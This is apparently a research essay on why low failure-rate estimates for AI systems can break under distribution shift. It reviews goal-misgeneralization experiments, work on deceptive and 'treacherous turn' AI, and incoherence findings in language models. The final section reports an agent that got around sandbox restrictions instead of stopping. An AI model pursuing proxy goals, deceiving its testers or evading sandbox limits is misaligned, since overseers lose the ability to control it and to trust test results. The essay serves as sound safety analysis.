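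Premises 1 and 4 are logical. Premise 1 follows from the definition of a failure probability. Premise 4 is about what a probability under one distribution implies about the probability under another, which can be checked with arithmetic. Premises 2 and 3 are empirical. Premise 2 could be false for a model that inspects one type of part on one production line, but new tools, new capabilities and events in the world make it plausible for a general assistant. Premise 3 depends on which goals training produces and how much damage they do in unfamiliar situations, so it has to be tested with experiments.

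The conclusion is fairly limited. Premise 3 describes what a model with a wrong goal does, but not how common such models are. Someone who thinks training nearly always produces the intended goal can accept all four premises and still expect little trouble, but they can't cite the low estimate as their reason.

Premise 2 also needs a careful reading, because almost every long input is extremely rare under any D. If each word of a 100-word project description had a one-in-ten chance of coming next, that exact description would have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and so would the descriptions that the testers did draw. This rarity is harmless if the description is about equally rare in deployment, so the important quantity is how much more likely the description is in deployment than under D.

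### How far a shift can raise the failure probability

Let p(x) be the probability of input x under D, and p′(x) its probability in deployment. Suppose that no input is more than r times as likely in deployment as under D, so that p′(x) ≤ r · p(x) for every x. Then, adding up over all the inputs on which the model fails:

Pr[failure in deployment] = Σ p′(x) ≤ Σ r · p(x)

= r · Pr[failure under D]

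So the failure probability rises at most r-fold. The importance-sampling formula gives the same result when we sample from D, because no failure then has a weight larger than r.

If the failure probability under D is 10⁻⁹ and r is 10⁶, the failure probability in deployment is at most 10⁻³. In a billion requests, a developer who expected about one catastrophe could face as many as a million. To guarantee a rate of 10⁻⁹ after such a shift, the developer would need a rate of 10⁻¹⁵ under D.

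A shift can reach this limit. Suppose one project description in a million involves an automated chemistry laboratory, and the engineering assistant fails on one in 1,000 of those descriptions and on nothing else. Its failure probability under D is 10⁻⁹. A customer then connects the assistant to such a laboratory and uses it only for that work. Every laboratory description becomes a million times as likely, and the failure probability rises to 10⁻³. If the customer had used the assistant only to design footbridges, the failure probability would have fallen to zero, even if footbridges were as rare under D as laboratories.

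The true change therefore depends on how the shift alters the probabilities of the failing inputs. It equals the average of p′(x)/p(x) over those inputs, weighted by their probability under D. Nobody can calculate that average without knowing which inputs fail, so a developer who has never seen a failure has to use r instead.

Unfortunately, r can be enormous even when a shift looks mild. Suppose D draws each word independently, as Wu and Hilton did with tokens. If every word of a 100-word input is 15 percent more likely in deployment, the whole input is 1.15¹⁰⁰, or about 1.2 million, times as likely. For 1,000 words, the factor is about 10⁶⁰. A developer who compared word frequencies before and after the shift would notice only a slight difference, even though the bound would be useless.

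Mechanism-based estimates can break in a similar way. Suppose the 20 features in the Alignment Research Center's example are independent under D, which puts the probability of a catastrophe at 10⁻⁴⁰. In deployment, one request in 100 is a new kind of project that activates all 20 at once, and other requests activate none. This raises the probability of a catastrophe to 10⁻², but each feature is still active on one input in 100, so someone who monitored the features one at a time would see no change.

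*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* suggests that auditors of catastrophic risk may prefer an estimator that tends to overestimate. This gives some protection against a shift, but only in proportion to the overestimate. An estimate that is ten times too high is still a safe upper limit when r is 10, but it can be too low by a factor of 100,000 when r is a million.

The paper's experiments, like Wu and Hilton's, compare each estimate with the true rate under the same distribution D. They therefore test how well an estimator handles rare events, but not how accurate its estimates remain when the distribution changes.

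### Inputs that D leaves out

If an input x can occur in deployment, so that p′(x) > 0, but has zero probability under D, so that p(x) = 0, then no finite r satisfies p′(x) ≤ r · p(x), and the bound no longer applies.

A safe assistant and a dangerous one could give identical answers to every project description D can produce, but differ on one description it never produces. Given that description, the safe assistant proposes a sound design and the dangerous one proposes a doomsday device. Both have a failure probability of exactly zero under D, so a perfect estimator would return zero for both. If one deployment request in 1,000 is that description, the dangerous assistant fails at a rate of 10⁻³ and the safe one never fails. This is enough to establish premise 4. Examining the assistants' internals might reveal a difference between them, but no correct estimate over D could reflect it.

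Wu and Hilton suggest a D wide enough to give some probability to anything that could appear in deployment. That would make r finite, though not necessarily small. If D gave the missing description a probability of 10⁻²⁰, r would be at least 10¹⁷, and the estimator would have to detect a failure that occurs once in 10²⁰ draws.

A more realistic hope is that D covers most of what happens in deployment. Let ε be the probability that a deployment input is one to which the factor r does not apply, either because D omits it or because it has become too much more likely. In the worst case the model fails on all such inputs, so the bound becomes:

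Pr[failure in deployment] ≤ r · Pr[failure under D] + ε

If ε is one in 10,000, the right-hand side can't fall below 10⁻⁴, whether the failure probability under D is 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹⁵. So beyond a certain point, better estimation over the same D doesn't improve the guarantee, and only information about the uncovered inputs would help. The worst case may be far too pessimistic, since a model with the intended goal might handle nearly all of the uncovered inputs well, but a developer would need a reason other than the estimate to believe that.

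### The Alignment Research Center's concession

The Alignment Research Center concedes much of this in an appendix on distributional shift, writing that such shifts mean its estimates "might be highly uninformative" about the true probability of catastrophe in practice. It responds that other approaches share this problem, since red teams that do adversarial training also want to find the catastrophic inputs likely to appear in practice, and these may be very different from the inputs used to train the system.

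Adversarial training probably has this problem. Wu and Hilton point out that training a model against inputs found by one search method generally gives weak protection against those found by another. The center's list of ways adversarial training can fail begins with users who explore inputs the red team never considered. This can happen even when the users aren't attackers and the model isn't deceptive.

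The center's reply works as a comparison of adversarial training and estimation. It treats the red team's process for producing inputs as an input distribution D, then asks how likely that process is to produce an input that triggers catastrophic behavior. If the red team would succeed once in a trillion attempts, it will almost certainly find nothing, while a good estimator could still detect the risk. Distribution shift is therefore no reason to prefer adversarial training to estimation.

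Two methods that rely on the same input distribution D miss the same inputs. A developer deciding whether to release a system with a low estimate therefore gets no extra protection against those inputs by using both. An estimate may also be easier to misread than a red team's report. Most people understand that a search can miss something, but a figure of 10⁻¹² looks like a forecast of what will happen in deployment, especially once someone has copied it into a summary that omits D.

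The center then considers a deceptive system, which may know that it will meet an input that offers a good opportunity to cause a catastrophe, when the red team doesn't know about this input or can't produce it. The center hopes to handle such cases by understanding the input distribution "as well as the AI system", so that the estimate includes whatever the system knows about future opportunities.

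That standard fits a planned trigger, but it helps much less when the system doesn't see the change coming either. If the engineering assistant has no idea that a customer will connect it to a laboratory, an estimator with all the assistant's knowledge would still give that event too little weight. The estimate would meet the center's standard and still be wrong about deployment.

### Danaher's objection

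The natural response to any worry about a powerful AI is to test it before releasing it. Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, calls this the empirical testing objection. According to this objection, developers can test the AI many times in a controlled environment that simulates real situations. If it seems benevolent throughout, they are entitled to believe that it is, and can release it.

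Danaher was writing about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* rejects this inference because the AI might take a treacherous turn after its release. Danaher compares Bostrom's argument to one that some theists, known as "sceptical theists", make when critics cite apparently pointless suffering as evidence against God. They reply that humans know too little to judge whether the suffering is really pointless. Bostrom similarly denies that we can infer what an AI is like from how it seems.

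Danaher thinks this doubt could have serious consequences. If an AI can hide its intelligence, then Google's self-driving car or IBM's Watson might already be waiting for a chance to do harm, and nothing they did could reassure anyone. He considers two opposite conclusions. One is that Bostrom's idea is absurd, because it applies only to AI David Hume's point that past sunrises can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, which people rightly ignore in everyday life. On this view, developers should carry on with careful testing. The other is that the doubt is justified, in which case people should be far more worried than Bostrom is and shut down all AI research. Danaher doesn't choose between them, but asks the participants in the debate to decide how much weight a merely possible scenario deserves.

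Yudkowsky accepts part of the charge. He says that observing the short-term effects of a strategic AI's outward behavior can never rule out a treacherous turn, because the AI can work out what its testers hope to see and show them that. His example is the con man with the five-dollar bills. But he denies that this makes all evidence worthless. He says developers have to get their evidence in other ways, such as by monitoring the AI's thoughts.

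He also rejects the comparison with theism. A con man has an obvious reason to cultivate a warm handshake, but it is much harder to see how malaria could serve a hidden good.

### What remains when the agent plans nothing

Yudkowsky's reply depends on an agent that knows about the testers and adapts to them. A model with an unplanned trigger doesn't adapt to its testers, so tests of it can be much more informative, depending on which inputs they include.

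Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have the intended goal or a proxy goal, an unintended goal that rewards nearly the same behavior in training. A model with the intended goal never fails, while one with the proxy goal fails in every distinguishing situation, meaning one in which the two goals call for different actions. The model passes 10,000 tests.

- If one test in 1,000 is a distinguishing situation, a model with the proxy goal would have had only about one chance in 22,000 of a clean record. The odds are now about 22,000 to one that it has the intended goal.
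- If the figure is one in a million, a model with the proxy goal would have passed 99 percent of the time, and the odds have hardly moved.
- If the tests contain no distinguishing situations, the odds are still exactly even.

A deceptive model that recognized every test would leave the odds at 1:1 in all these cases. Without deception, the tests are uninformative only where the two goals lead to the same behavior, and adding situations where they lead to different behavior would fix that. So part of Yudkowsky's answer still holds for models like the smile-maximizer, whose early record proves little even though it isn't deceiving anyone.

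This partly answers the objection that such doubt makes all evidence worthless. For a model that plans nothing, evidence loses value as the inputs change, and the bound shows by how much. After a shift with r = 10, for example, 10,000 clean runs exclude failure rates above about three in 1,000 instead of three in 10,000. Similarly, we can doubt that a self-driving car with an excellent record on dry roads will be safe on ice without suspecting it of waiting for a chance to misbehave, and its record is still good evidence about dry roads.

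The comparison with Hume needs a separate answer because premises 1 and 4 also apply to sunrises. Strictly speaking, yesterday's sunrise came from a different distribution than tomorrow's. Yudkowsky similarly points out that samples drawn from a barrel give a statistical guarantee only about that barrel. Nobody can prove that an electron's mass before January 1, 2017 and its mass after come from the same barrel, but the inference from one to the other is still extremely probable. He thinks doubting such an inference requires a substantive reason to believe the barrels differ.

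Premises 2 and 3 have to provide that reason. The smile-maximizer has a wrong goal and encounters a change that exposes it, but only because Yudkowsky designed the example that way. For an actual model, someone would have to show that its goal is likely to differ from the intended one and that deployment is likely to expose the difference. If nobody can show either, Danaher's complaint about giving too much weight to a bare possibility would be fair.

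Even then, the more radical of his two conclusions wouldn't follow. The doubt concerns inputs that D covers badly, so it is a reason to limit a system to familiar work, or to retest it after a change, before it is one to stop all AI research. For a general assistant, though, such inputs may be numerous and hard to recognize.

Danaher comes close to the non-deceptive argument. Theists believe that God made everything, so for them everything people experience is some evidence of what God intends. But people would know an AI only from its behavior in a contrived test environment, which he says supports weaker inferences. The inferences would be weaker even if the AI had never considered misleading anyone.

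His version of the testing objection also depends largely on the test environment being "ecologically valid", meaning that it reproduces the situations the AI will meet in the real world. If it does, r is close to 1, and a model that plans nothing will fail about as often in the tests as in deployment. The simulation doesn't have to look real, provided it presents the same choices, because the model isn't checking whether the situation is real. About 3,000 simulated laboratory projects would give a 95 percent chance of exposing the engineering assistant's failure, but somebody would first have to think of including a laboratory in the tests.

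## How a wrong goal can pass training and appear later

The engineering assistant and the smile-maximizer are invented, so evidence that a real system can learn a wrong goal and act on it has to come from elsewhere. Since 2022, researchers have trained small agents that earn almost full reward in training, then competently pursue the wrong goal in situations they haven't met before.

### The first demonstrations

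Langosco, Koch and colleagues published several such cases in 2022, and *Institutional AI* (2026) describes three of them. One used CoinRun, a video game in which a character gets past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent still handled the obstacles well but ignored the coin and headed for the end of the level. In a maze game, cheese always appeared near the upper right corner during training, and the agent later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In a third game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent collected all the keys, although half of them were useless.

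The reward was correct in all these games. The agent received it for getting the coin or the cheese, or for opening a chest, so a developer who checked the reward function would have found no mistake. A correct reward distinguishes goal misgeneralization from specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly chosen measure of success. Shah, Varma and colleagues added more examples the same year in a paper subtitled *Why correct specifications aren't enough for correct goals*.

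A goal is "wrong" here if it differs from what the designers had in mind, though training may never have distinguished the two. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) describes another of the 2022 mazes, in which agents learned to reach a yellow diamond. When the researchers then offered them a red diamond and a yellow line, the agents tended to go for the yellow line, although the researchers had meant the shape to matter. Going by color and going by shape had earned the same reward in every training maze.

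Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this into a formal definition. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if two things hold:

- On the training distributions, it does as well as possible by the intended goal.
- On some new distributions, it does as well as possible by another goal and very badly by the intended one.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's labels. If the engineer makes no mistakes on the training examples, a model that reports whether the code is correct earns the same reward as one that reports what the engineer would think. The two models give different answers only on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

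Friedl and colleagues prove that if two goals recommend the same behavior throughout training, a training method that doesn't favor one perfectly performing agent over another may produce the one with the wrong goal. The proof doesn't establish how likely this is. Real training methods do favor some agents, because some rules are easier to learn than others, and this could make the wrong goal more or less likely.

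### How a proxy goal can pass as near-optimal

That proof covers training with no distinguishing situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show why including a few might not be enough to correct the agent.

They call each fully specified situation, such as one maze with its walls and its cheese, a level. The agent's return on a level is the total reward it collects there, with later rewards counting slightly less, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then sort levels by comparing the intended goal with a proxy goal. On a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. On a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than some amount C short of the best possible return under the intended goal. Two more numbers describe the distribution shift:

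- α is the share of distinguishing levels in training.
- β is their share in deployment, which is larger.

Finally, because no training run finds the perfect policy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training can stop at any policy whose average return is within a training tolerance, ε, of the best possible.

By their Theorem 1, if α is no larger than ε, there is a policy that is within the tolerance in training, pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, and falls more than β × C short of the best possible return there.

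Take ε = 0.01, α = 0.001, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, and consider an agent that always follows the proxy goal. On 99.9 percent of training levels this costs it nothing. On the remaining 0.1 percent it loses at most the whole return, which is 1. Its average shortfall is therefore small in training and large in deployment:

Training: at most 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, well inside the tolerance of 0.01

Deployment: more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

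The agent has lost almost half of the available return, although the agent itself has not changed. Some distinguishing levels are now at least 900 times as common, so the factor r from the previous section is at least 900.

The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they are characterizing a possibility, not modeling which policies training tends to produce. The danger can also persist after α exceeds ε. An agent that loses slightly more than 0.5 on each distinguishing level would stay within a tolerance of 0.01 until those levels made up almost 2 percent of training. A proxy goal that loses less on each of these levels can survive when they make up a larger share of training.

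Passing training is also easier than passing a careful test. At α = 0.001, the agent's failures barely affect its average score, but a tester who looked at them individually could see the agent walking past the cheese, provided the batch was large enough to include some distinguishing levels.

### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained agents in three simple environments, each a 13-by-13 maze with a mouse. They built one generator for levels that are mostly non-distinguishing and another for levels that are mostly distinguishing, so they could set α. They tried values from 0.00001 to 0.1, along with 0 and 1, and tested each agent on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator.

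Their ordinary training method, domain randomization, draws every batch of levels at random from one fixed mixture. The last column gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels at which this method stopped producing agents with the wrong goal.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
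| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

Ten percent is a large share. At the settings used, an agent in Cheese in the Corner trained on about 1.6 million mazes. When 1 percent of the mazes had randomly placed cheese, the agent trained on nearly 16,000 such mazes and still learned to go to the corner. By contrast, Langosco and colleagues had found that placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of levels was enough to fix the agent in a version of CoinRun.

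Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked whether agents with low scores on the distinguishing levels had stopped working altogether. They scored the same runs on the proxy goal, which they had never rewarded. Where the score for cheese fell, the score for reaching the corner or the dish rose. The agents also did well on non-distinguishing levels, so they could still find their way through a maze.

A further experiment in Cheese on a Dish shows that the threshold depends partly on the length of training. At a share of 0.1 percent, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. This fits the theorem, since more training should lower ε. At smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps gave little improvement.

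The other experiment changed how the agent saw the maze. The researchers had recorded the dish's position in six layers of the agent's input and the cheese's position in only one, to make the dish easier to notice. When they recorded each in one layer, all the training methods were fairly robust, even at small shares, so the result depends partly on a bias they built in. Real proxies probably often have a similar advantage, because people tend to measure what is easy to observe, but the maze experiments don't measure how large that advantage usually is.

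### Training on the situations where the agent does worst

A developer who knew which levels were distinguishing could add more of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that nobody knows this, and use regret to look for them. A policy's regret on a level is the best return any policy could get there minus its own return. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is reachable and away from the corner.

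The paper's alternative to ordinary training uses an objective called minimax expected regret. An adversary chooses the levels on which the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains to make that regret as small as possible. Theorem 2 states that any policy within ε of the best possible result on this objective is also within ε of the best possible return in deployment, whatever the mixture of levels there.

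The agent can see the whole maze, so some policy has zero regret in every maze. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the one it meets in deployment. The proof does not depend on α or β. In the worked example, the agent that follows the proxy goal has a regret of more than 0.5 on a single distinguishing level, which is 50 times the tolerance, so an adversary that finds one such level can rule the agent out.

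The guarantee holds only if the adversary can produce the levels that matter and the reward is correct on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that reward functions may well be wrong in rare corner cases. The guarantee is also weaker when the agent can't see everything. If two levels look the same to the agent but require opposite actions, no single policy can do well on both. Some regret is then unavoidable, and the contest gives the agent no incentive to reduce its regret on other levels below that amount.

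The adversary must also search for levels with high regret, rather than just low return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested an adversary that searched for low return in Cheese in the Corner. For most values of α they tried, about 80 percent of the levels it collected were mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. No agent can score in such a maze, so the agents learned almost nothing and did badly even on ordinary levels.

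Practical versions of the contest only approximate the theorem. The researchers used two, which differ in how the adversary gets its levels:

- Prioritized level replay samples levels from the ordinary training mixture, keeps those with the highest estimated regret, and trains the agent on them again.
- ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the levels it has kept, so it can produce many variants of a useful one.

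Both methods did better than ordinary training in most cases. In Cheese in the Corner, they produced agents that went for the cheese when 1 percent of the underlying levels were distinguishing, and some versions did so with a smaller share. When the researchers gave ACCEL exact regret values from a program that solves each maze, it was robust in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

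At α = 0, ACCEL had no distinguishing level to start from, so the outcome depended on which edits it could make. In the main experiments, it could add or remove walls and move the mouse's starting point, but it could not move the cheese away from the corner. It therefore never made a distinguishing level, and the agents learned the wrong goal. The researchers then allowed an edit that put the cheese in a random place, or that changed whether keys or chests were scarce. This version succeeded even at α = 0. But somebody had to write the edit that moves the cheese, and the editor could not have added anything that the maze format doesn't include.

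The methods can also fail when distinguishing levels are available. Without a program that solves the maze, the adversary has to estimate the best possible return, and it uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved on that level. In Keys and Chests, an agent is unlikely to do very well by chance on a level with few chests. The estimate is then too low, the agent's regret looks small, and the adversary passes over the level that would have corrected the agent. ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in this setting. Moving the cheese around a single maze also revealed positions where even some of the better agents failed.

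### Agents with longer training histories, and language models

The grid-world agents learned one task from scratch, but developers train modern AI systems in several stages, some of which aim to change what earlier stages taught. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how training in stages affects an agent's goals. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Most of the agents then went through a second stage of training with a second object. They tested the agents in mazes that contained two objects, using all 276 pairs from a set of 24, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

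Each agent chose fairly consistently between unfamiliar objects, even though nothing in the training determined how it should choose. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, fitted to three quarters of the pairs. In 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Shape usually mattered more than color.

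Agents also kept valuing features of their first object after the second stage, even when the second object didn't have them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new one, so reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. A final round of corrective training may therefore leave in place an earlier goal that affects only the choices that round didn't cover.

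This supports the grid-world picture in one important respect, because the agents consistently pursued something in situations outside their training. But they were small networks in mazes, and the evidence on language models is less direct.

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad material makes it behave badly across many subjects. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes this, along with goal misgeneralization, as a way models generalize beyond what their developers intended. It lists harmful advice, reward hacking and even unpopular tastes in art among the training data that have produced the effect. Dubiński and colleagues' work with poisoned fish recipes is part of the same line of research.

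The mouse in the mazes got a reward only for reaching the cheese, while the fine-tuned models learned from bad examples. The fine-tuning experiments are therefore good evidence that language models sometimes generalize in unexpected ways, but weaker evidence that a correct reward can give them a wrong goal.

For AI agents that carry out long tasks, an obvious candidate for a proxy goal is producing work that appears correct. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, points out that training on feedback may reward such work instead of work that is correct. Over a long task, even a small difference between the two could affect many actions before anyone notices it. The survey also considers a common remedy, having a second model grade both each step and the result. Most of the evidence for this remedy comes from mathematics, where a grader can check one step at a time. According to the survey,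 this evidence doesn't show that such grading would detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective across a long series of steps.

Friedl and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion about the same proxy. If the people who grade the answers make mistakes that a model can learn to predict, the reward favors the proxy, and every model that does perfectly in training predicts the graders instead of answering honestly. If the graders make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either kind of model, as in the maze problem. Both results assume a perfectly capable model, and neither gives a probability.

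There are no figures for language models comparable to the percentages in the table. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could set α because they had written down both goals and built the levels around them. The developer of a general assistant doesn't have a list of the goals that training has not ruled out, so they can't easily say what share of the training data distinguishes between them.

### Whether a wrong goal is enough for a catastrophe

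A mouse that sits in the wrong corner does no harm. The Alignment Research Center argues that catastrophic actions are so complex that AI systems "cannot randomly stumble into" them. One might conclude that a system won't cause a catastrophe unless it is secretly planning one.

The argument holds for random errors, but an agent with a wrong goal makes systematic ones. Suppose the mouse needs 20 particular moves to reach the corner, with four possible directions for each move. Random moves would follow that route about once in a trillion attempts. The trained mouse follows it routinely because it chooses every move by the same rule. Similarly, a capable system with a wrong goal could make all 50 design choices for a doomsday device because they lead to something it values, without deceiving anyone.

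The center contrasts deceptive models with benign ones, but a model with a proxy goal fits neither category well. It isn't pretending, so it has no pretense to drop by mistake during testing. On familiar inputs, it could cause catastrophes as rarely as a benign model does.

Part of the objection still holds, though. A wrong goal leads to catastrophe only if a disaster would serve that goal and the agent has the means and ability to cause one. Theorem 1 does not address these conditions. A shortfall of 0.45 could mean that a mouse missed its cheese or an assistant wrote reports that looked better than they were. Most wrong goals in most situations probably lead to wasted effort, not mass death. The experiments therefore support the claim that a wrong goal can appear after a shift, but they do not show how often the result would be catastrophic.

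### Whether capable models fail coherently

The reply to the complexity argument assumes that a system will keep to its goal over many steps. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned this assumption in a blog post. He argued that much of the fear of misaligned AI assumes a superintelligent system would pursue a single goal very consistently. Humans, whom he called a hot mess, are intelligent but often inconsistent, and their aims change over time. An AI might also go wrong through inconsistency, without pursuing any particular goal.

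Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, tested the idea on language models in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They ran each model many times on the same task and split its error into bias and variance. Bias is the part that stays the same from run to run, as when a model always picks the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance.

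If a coding agent passes a software test in nine runs out of ten, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, its average squared error is 0.1. Its average score is 0.9, which is 0.1 below the target of 1, so the squared bias is 0.01. The remaining 0.09 is variance. Variance makes up 90 percent of the error, so the agent's error-incoherence is 90 percent. An agent that failed the test every time would have an error-incoherence of zero, because all of its error would be bias.

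The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. This held even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy.

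Hägele and colleagues also trained transformers of various sizes to imitate a simple optimization procedure step by step. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

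If they are right, long harmful projects become less likely. An agent with a 99 percent chance of staying on course at each step completes a 100-step plan about 37 percent of the time. With a 95 percent chance, it does so about 0.6 percent of the time.

However, the error-incoherence measure handles rare failures poorly. The post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that a model with tiny errors can have very high error-incoherence and may still pursue goals against people's interests. In the coding example, error-incoherence on a single pass-or-fail test equals the pass rate, so an agent that causes a disaster in one run out of a million would score 99.9999 percent, even if it carried out that disaster with perfect consistency from beginning to end. The post also argues that the paper more or less assumes away deceptive models. Another post, *another short critique of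 the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion.

These objections don't refute the main finding. Longer tasks are generally harder, and a lower pass rate alone would reduce error-incoherence on a single test, yet the researchers saw it increase.

The larger problem is that the tasks were not designed to expose a wrong goal. A mouse that always goes to the corner would have low error-incoherence on mazes with the cheese elsewhere, but the test would have to include those mazes. Hägele and colleagues used tasks with clear right answers and believe that the training objectives for them were not seriously wrong. They warn that where an objective is badly specified, bias could come to dominate as models improve, because they expect the other errors to shrink toward zero. Those other errors include the gap between a model's behavior and its training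 objective, and goal misgeneralization is one form of that gap. Theorem 1 shows that goal misgeneralization can be nearly zero in training and large after a shift, so progress on familiar tasks is weak evidence that it has gone away.

Brown and Young's agents were fairly consistent in new situations, while the language model results point the other way. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they measured different things in very different systems. Much depends on whether training for long tasks will make language models better at holding to an aim. Developers have good reason to want this, since an agent that loses track of its aim does its job badly.

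Making a model more consistent doesn't make its goal right. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts at a question reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts but left bias unchanged. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention a related concern from Ngo and colleagues that keeping an agent competent in new situations could make matters worse if its goal is wrong, because the agent would pursue that goal more effectively.

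## New tools, new capabilities and a changed world

The failure probability Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D, depends on the model M, the detector C and the input distribution D. The bound on how far a shift can raise this probability assumes that only D changes. But after release, a customer may connect the engineering assistant to new equipment, the developer may replace it with a better version, or the world around it may change over 20 years. These events affect different parts of the expression, so an earlier estimate can be wrong for different reasons.

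### Which part of the estimate changes

Suppose the assistant advises the operators of chemical plants and has learned to value quiet control rooms instead of safe plants. One request in 10,000 involves a gas alarm that keeps sounding, and the assistant replies, "Disconnect the alarm." During testing, an engineer reads the reply and ignores it, so the detector records no failure. Then a customer gives the assistant a tool that operates the plant's equipment. The same reply now disconnects the alarm, a large leak goes unnoticed, and the failure rate rises from zero to one in 10,000.

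The assistant is the same function as before, so the whole change is in D. Requests now contain a line describing the tool, and the assistant also reads whatever the tool sends back. No finite r covers this change, because D previously had no requests with that line. The detector can also stay the same, provided it reads the input together with the output. A detector that saw only the three words couldn't distinguish advice from a command and would need replacing.

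A new capability changes M. Suppose the assistant had the tool from the start, but a software lock protects the alarm. The old version can't get past the lock, so it reports a faulty alarm and does no harm. A new version, M′, receives the same requests and works out how to open the lock. The bound relates one model's failure rates under two distributions, so it can't be used to apply M's failure rate of zero to M′, even though D hasn't changed and r is 1.

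Some gains in capability come through D. A model that reads a technical manual during deployment can do more with the same parameters, because the new knowledge is in its input. Other gains could count as changes to either M or D, depending on how M is defined. A developer who lets a model run for days instead of minutes changes M if M means the whole running system, but changes the inputs if M means only the network that produces the next word.

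A change in the world can change how an action should be classified. Suppose the assistant also advises laboratories, and in one request in 1,000 it recommends a cheap but careless way to dispose of virus samples. This might cause a few infections while nearly everyone is immune, but it could start a pandemic twenty years after routine vaccination ends. The detector should then return 1 instead of 0, even though the request, the assistant and the reply may be the same. The inputs will probably change too, since laboratories will ask about new vaccines and rules.

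We can write this as a change of D by adding the state of the world, w, to the input and having the detector evaluate x, M(x) and w together. But w reaches the model only if somebody describes it in the request, so an estimator that examines only the model and its inputs can't detect that the population has lost its immunity. Of the three changes, only the new tool is purely a change of D.

### A limitation that hides a wrong goal

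In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) call a system "suboptimality aligned" if it has the wrong goal but behaves well in training because of some deficiency, error or limitation in how it pursues that goal. For example, it might have too little computing power, reason badly or lack information. A capability gain that removes the limitation can expose the wrong goal.

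Their example is a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence. It wrongly believes that vacuuming destroys dirt. If it expects vacuuming to eliminate a kilogram of stuff and standing still to eliminate none, it vacuums. Once it learns that the dirt only moves into a bag, it has no reason to continue.

The mouse that ran to the corner of its maze behaved well only while the cheese was there, so moving the cheese exposed its proxy goal. Moving the dirt to a different room wouldn't expose the robot's goal, because the misinformed robot cleans every room, even though a well-informed robot with the same goal would neglect them all. Testers would have to change what the robot knows. They could explain where the dirt goes, if they had thought to ask whether its good behavior rested on a mistake.

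In this example the result is only a dirty room. The danger is greater when the ability a system lacks is one it would need to do large-scale harm, as with the smile-maximizer before it has nanotechnology.

### Models that stopped giving up

In 2026, several organizations published accounts of AI agents that went beyond what their developers or testers had authorized. None of these incidents was a catastrophe as the Alignment Research Center defines the term, and much of the evidence comes from the organizations that built or tested the agents. However, these agents were much more capable than the agents in mazes.

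OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained to work on its own for very long periods. Developers usually let such models act only inside a sandbox, a computer environment with restricted access to outside systems. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into these restrictions. The new model often kept trying and sometimes got around them. This behavior appeared during limited internal use, and OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured it. The company paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, added monitoring that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and then restored limited access.

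The main change was in M, and it resembles suboptimality alignment because the earlier models' habit of giving up could have hidden a willingness to break restrictions. But the training for long tasks could also have created that willingness, and it's unclear from OpenAI's account which happened. The inputs had changed too, because after hours of work a model is responding to a long record of its own failed attempts, which a short test never produces.

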